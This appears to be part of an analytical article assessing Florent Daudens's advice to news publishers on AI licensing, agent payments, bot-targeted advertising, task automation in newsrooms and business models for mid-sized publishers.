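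The news organisations most like O'Reilly are specialist publishers. Daudens's own examples seem plausible: a financial publisher whose data appears in a compliance officer's software, and a health publisher whose evidence a clinician can query. A general newspaper would have to find a subject on which it has information beyond the public record, then pay people to keep the dataset current. Few are ready to do this. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spoke at the Copenhagen summit, said very few news organisations structure their data properly.

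### Are agents paying yet?

Daudens told publishers to worry less about training and more about inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Training, he wrote, is "a one-time event" for which a publisher gets paid once, while chatbots look things up millions of times a day. He is right about publishers that sell an archive for a lump sum, but developers keep training new models, and newspapers keep producing new material for them. Some licences already pay every year. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million annually for both training and the display of Times material in Amazon's products. For a publisher that can get such a contract, the distinction between training income and inference income matters little.

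Few publishers can, which is why payment by agents is attractive. So far it is mostly a prospect. In May 2026 the Reuters Institute still described it as something people might one day authorise their agents to do. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* says that bots usually take publishers' content without paying and that many sites block as many bots as they can.

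Publishers have begun to earn from machines in other ways. Time magazine serves advertisements meant for bots. Journal du Net's *Après AppNexus/Xandr et Scope3, Paul-Antoine Strullu se lance dans la pub* (2026) reported in November on Doubleshift, a French start-up that inserts advertisements into the pages crawlers receive but not the pages people see. *NewsGuard AI* (Labbé, 2026) discusses a chatbot that NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, announced in September for France and several other European countries. NewsGuard pays the publishers whose work the chatbot cites. This is income from inference, as Daudens predicted, but it comes from a company that chose to pay rather than from an agent with a wallet.

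He made three forecasts for the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. He was right that publishers would experiment with charging per crawl or per interaction, though this was easy to predict because Cloudflare's trial was already under way. He also expected subscriptions combined with small payments to start emerging, but there is little sign of that in news. His boldest forecast was that payment protocols for agents would "go mainstream". They clearly haven't in news, though they may be doing so in other kinds of commerce.

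"Blocking AI is not a strategy. Pricing AI is," Daudens concluded. But a publisher can only charge a bot it can block, so the pricing he recommends depends on blocking. He also has a commercial interest in this advice, since Mizal makes tools for publishers who follow it, and he openly includes the company's login link in the post. He may still be right about where readers are going, but his interest is a reason to want revenue figures before rebuilding a newsroom's archive for machines.

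### What to automate and what to keep

Daudens asks people in his workshops to sort their tasks into three groups. "Automate" is for work that AI does from start to finish and a person reviews, such as routine monitoring, formatting and first summaries. "Co-pilot" is for shared work, in which the AI drafts and the journalist rewrites, or the AI checks a fact and the journalist verifies it. "Never AI" is for tasks whose value comes from a person doing them, including relationships with sources, ethical decisions and the choice to publish or kill a story.

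He tested the sorting on six journalists whom Wired and the Wall Street Journal had profiled on the same day. Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune automates the most. He gives AI tools a headline and source documents, then rewrites and checks the draft they produce and adds reporting. He had published more than 600 stories this way since the previous July, and his editor says "more than 50% is Nick". Jasmine Sun has told Claude never to write a sentence for her. She uses it as an editor to challenge her drafts, and says it makes her work harder.

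"None of them is wrong," Daudens wrote, because the exercise is meant to make people decide what their own role is. It does that well, but it leaves everything to the journalist, and Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute, thinks this debate has neglected the audience. His *Should journalists use AI for writing?* cites a survey in which 43% of Americans were comfortable with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, but only 25% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight. He cautions that people may behave differently from what they tell a survey, and he expects them to grow more accepting.

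Simon's other objection is harder to answer. Most news is already generic, and cheaper production tempts publishers to make more of it instead of spending the time saved on better reporting. Lichtenberg's way of working could carry that risk, unlike Sun's. Daudens shares the concern, at least in principle. In an endorsement printed in Lewis, Zamith and Dodds's *Journalism in the Age of AI*, he agreed that the "hamster wheel" was the wrong path and that journalists should use AI to elevate their work. But when a product lets one person cover more in a week, the publisher who buys it decides whether to use it for better reporting or more generic news.

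### Advice for mid-sized publishers

In February 2026 Daudens told Twipe that mid-sized publishers could follow one of two models. They can become premium brands built around individual journalists' voices, because he thinks people will pay for someone they trust to sift through the noise. Or they can become distribution platforms that sell data feeds, fact-checking and other services, which he admitted is harder for a single mid-sized company. Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard, similarly predicted in Copenhagen that the news market may split into luxury and commodity ends, with most of today's publishers stuck in a dangerous middle. The premium model looks more realistic for a paper with a loyal readership and few engineers, though not every mid-sized paper has voices people will pay for.

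The platform model would be easier if publishers shared the engineering. "You can compete on journalism, but not on the plumbing," Daudens told Twipe, and he urged publishers to share code instead of just forming committees. He suspects they hold back because they see AI as a competitive advantage and many lack the technical skill to contribute. Mizal's own business is this kind of engineering, so his advice raises the awkward question of how much of its code it will share.

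Twipe also asked him about Moltbook, a message board where AI agents post and reply to one another, and OpenClaw, software for agents that take actions on their own. He found the phenomenon "both weird and fun", and thought it useful because it let the public see what a world of cooperating agents might look like. He also wondered how anyone can tell that an account really belongs to an agent, where the agent's expertise comes from, what its goals are, and how far people should trust it. Publishers who want to sell to agents will need answers that x402 can't provide. A transaction hash proves that an agent has paid for an article, but doesn't show whether the agent will report it accurately or name the newspaper it came from.
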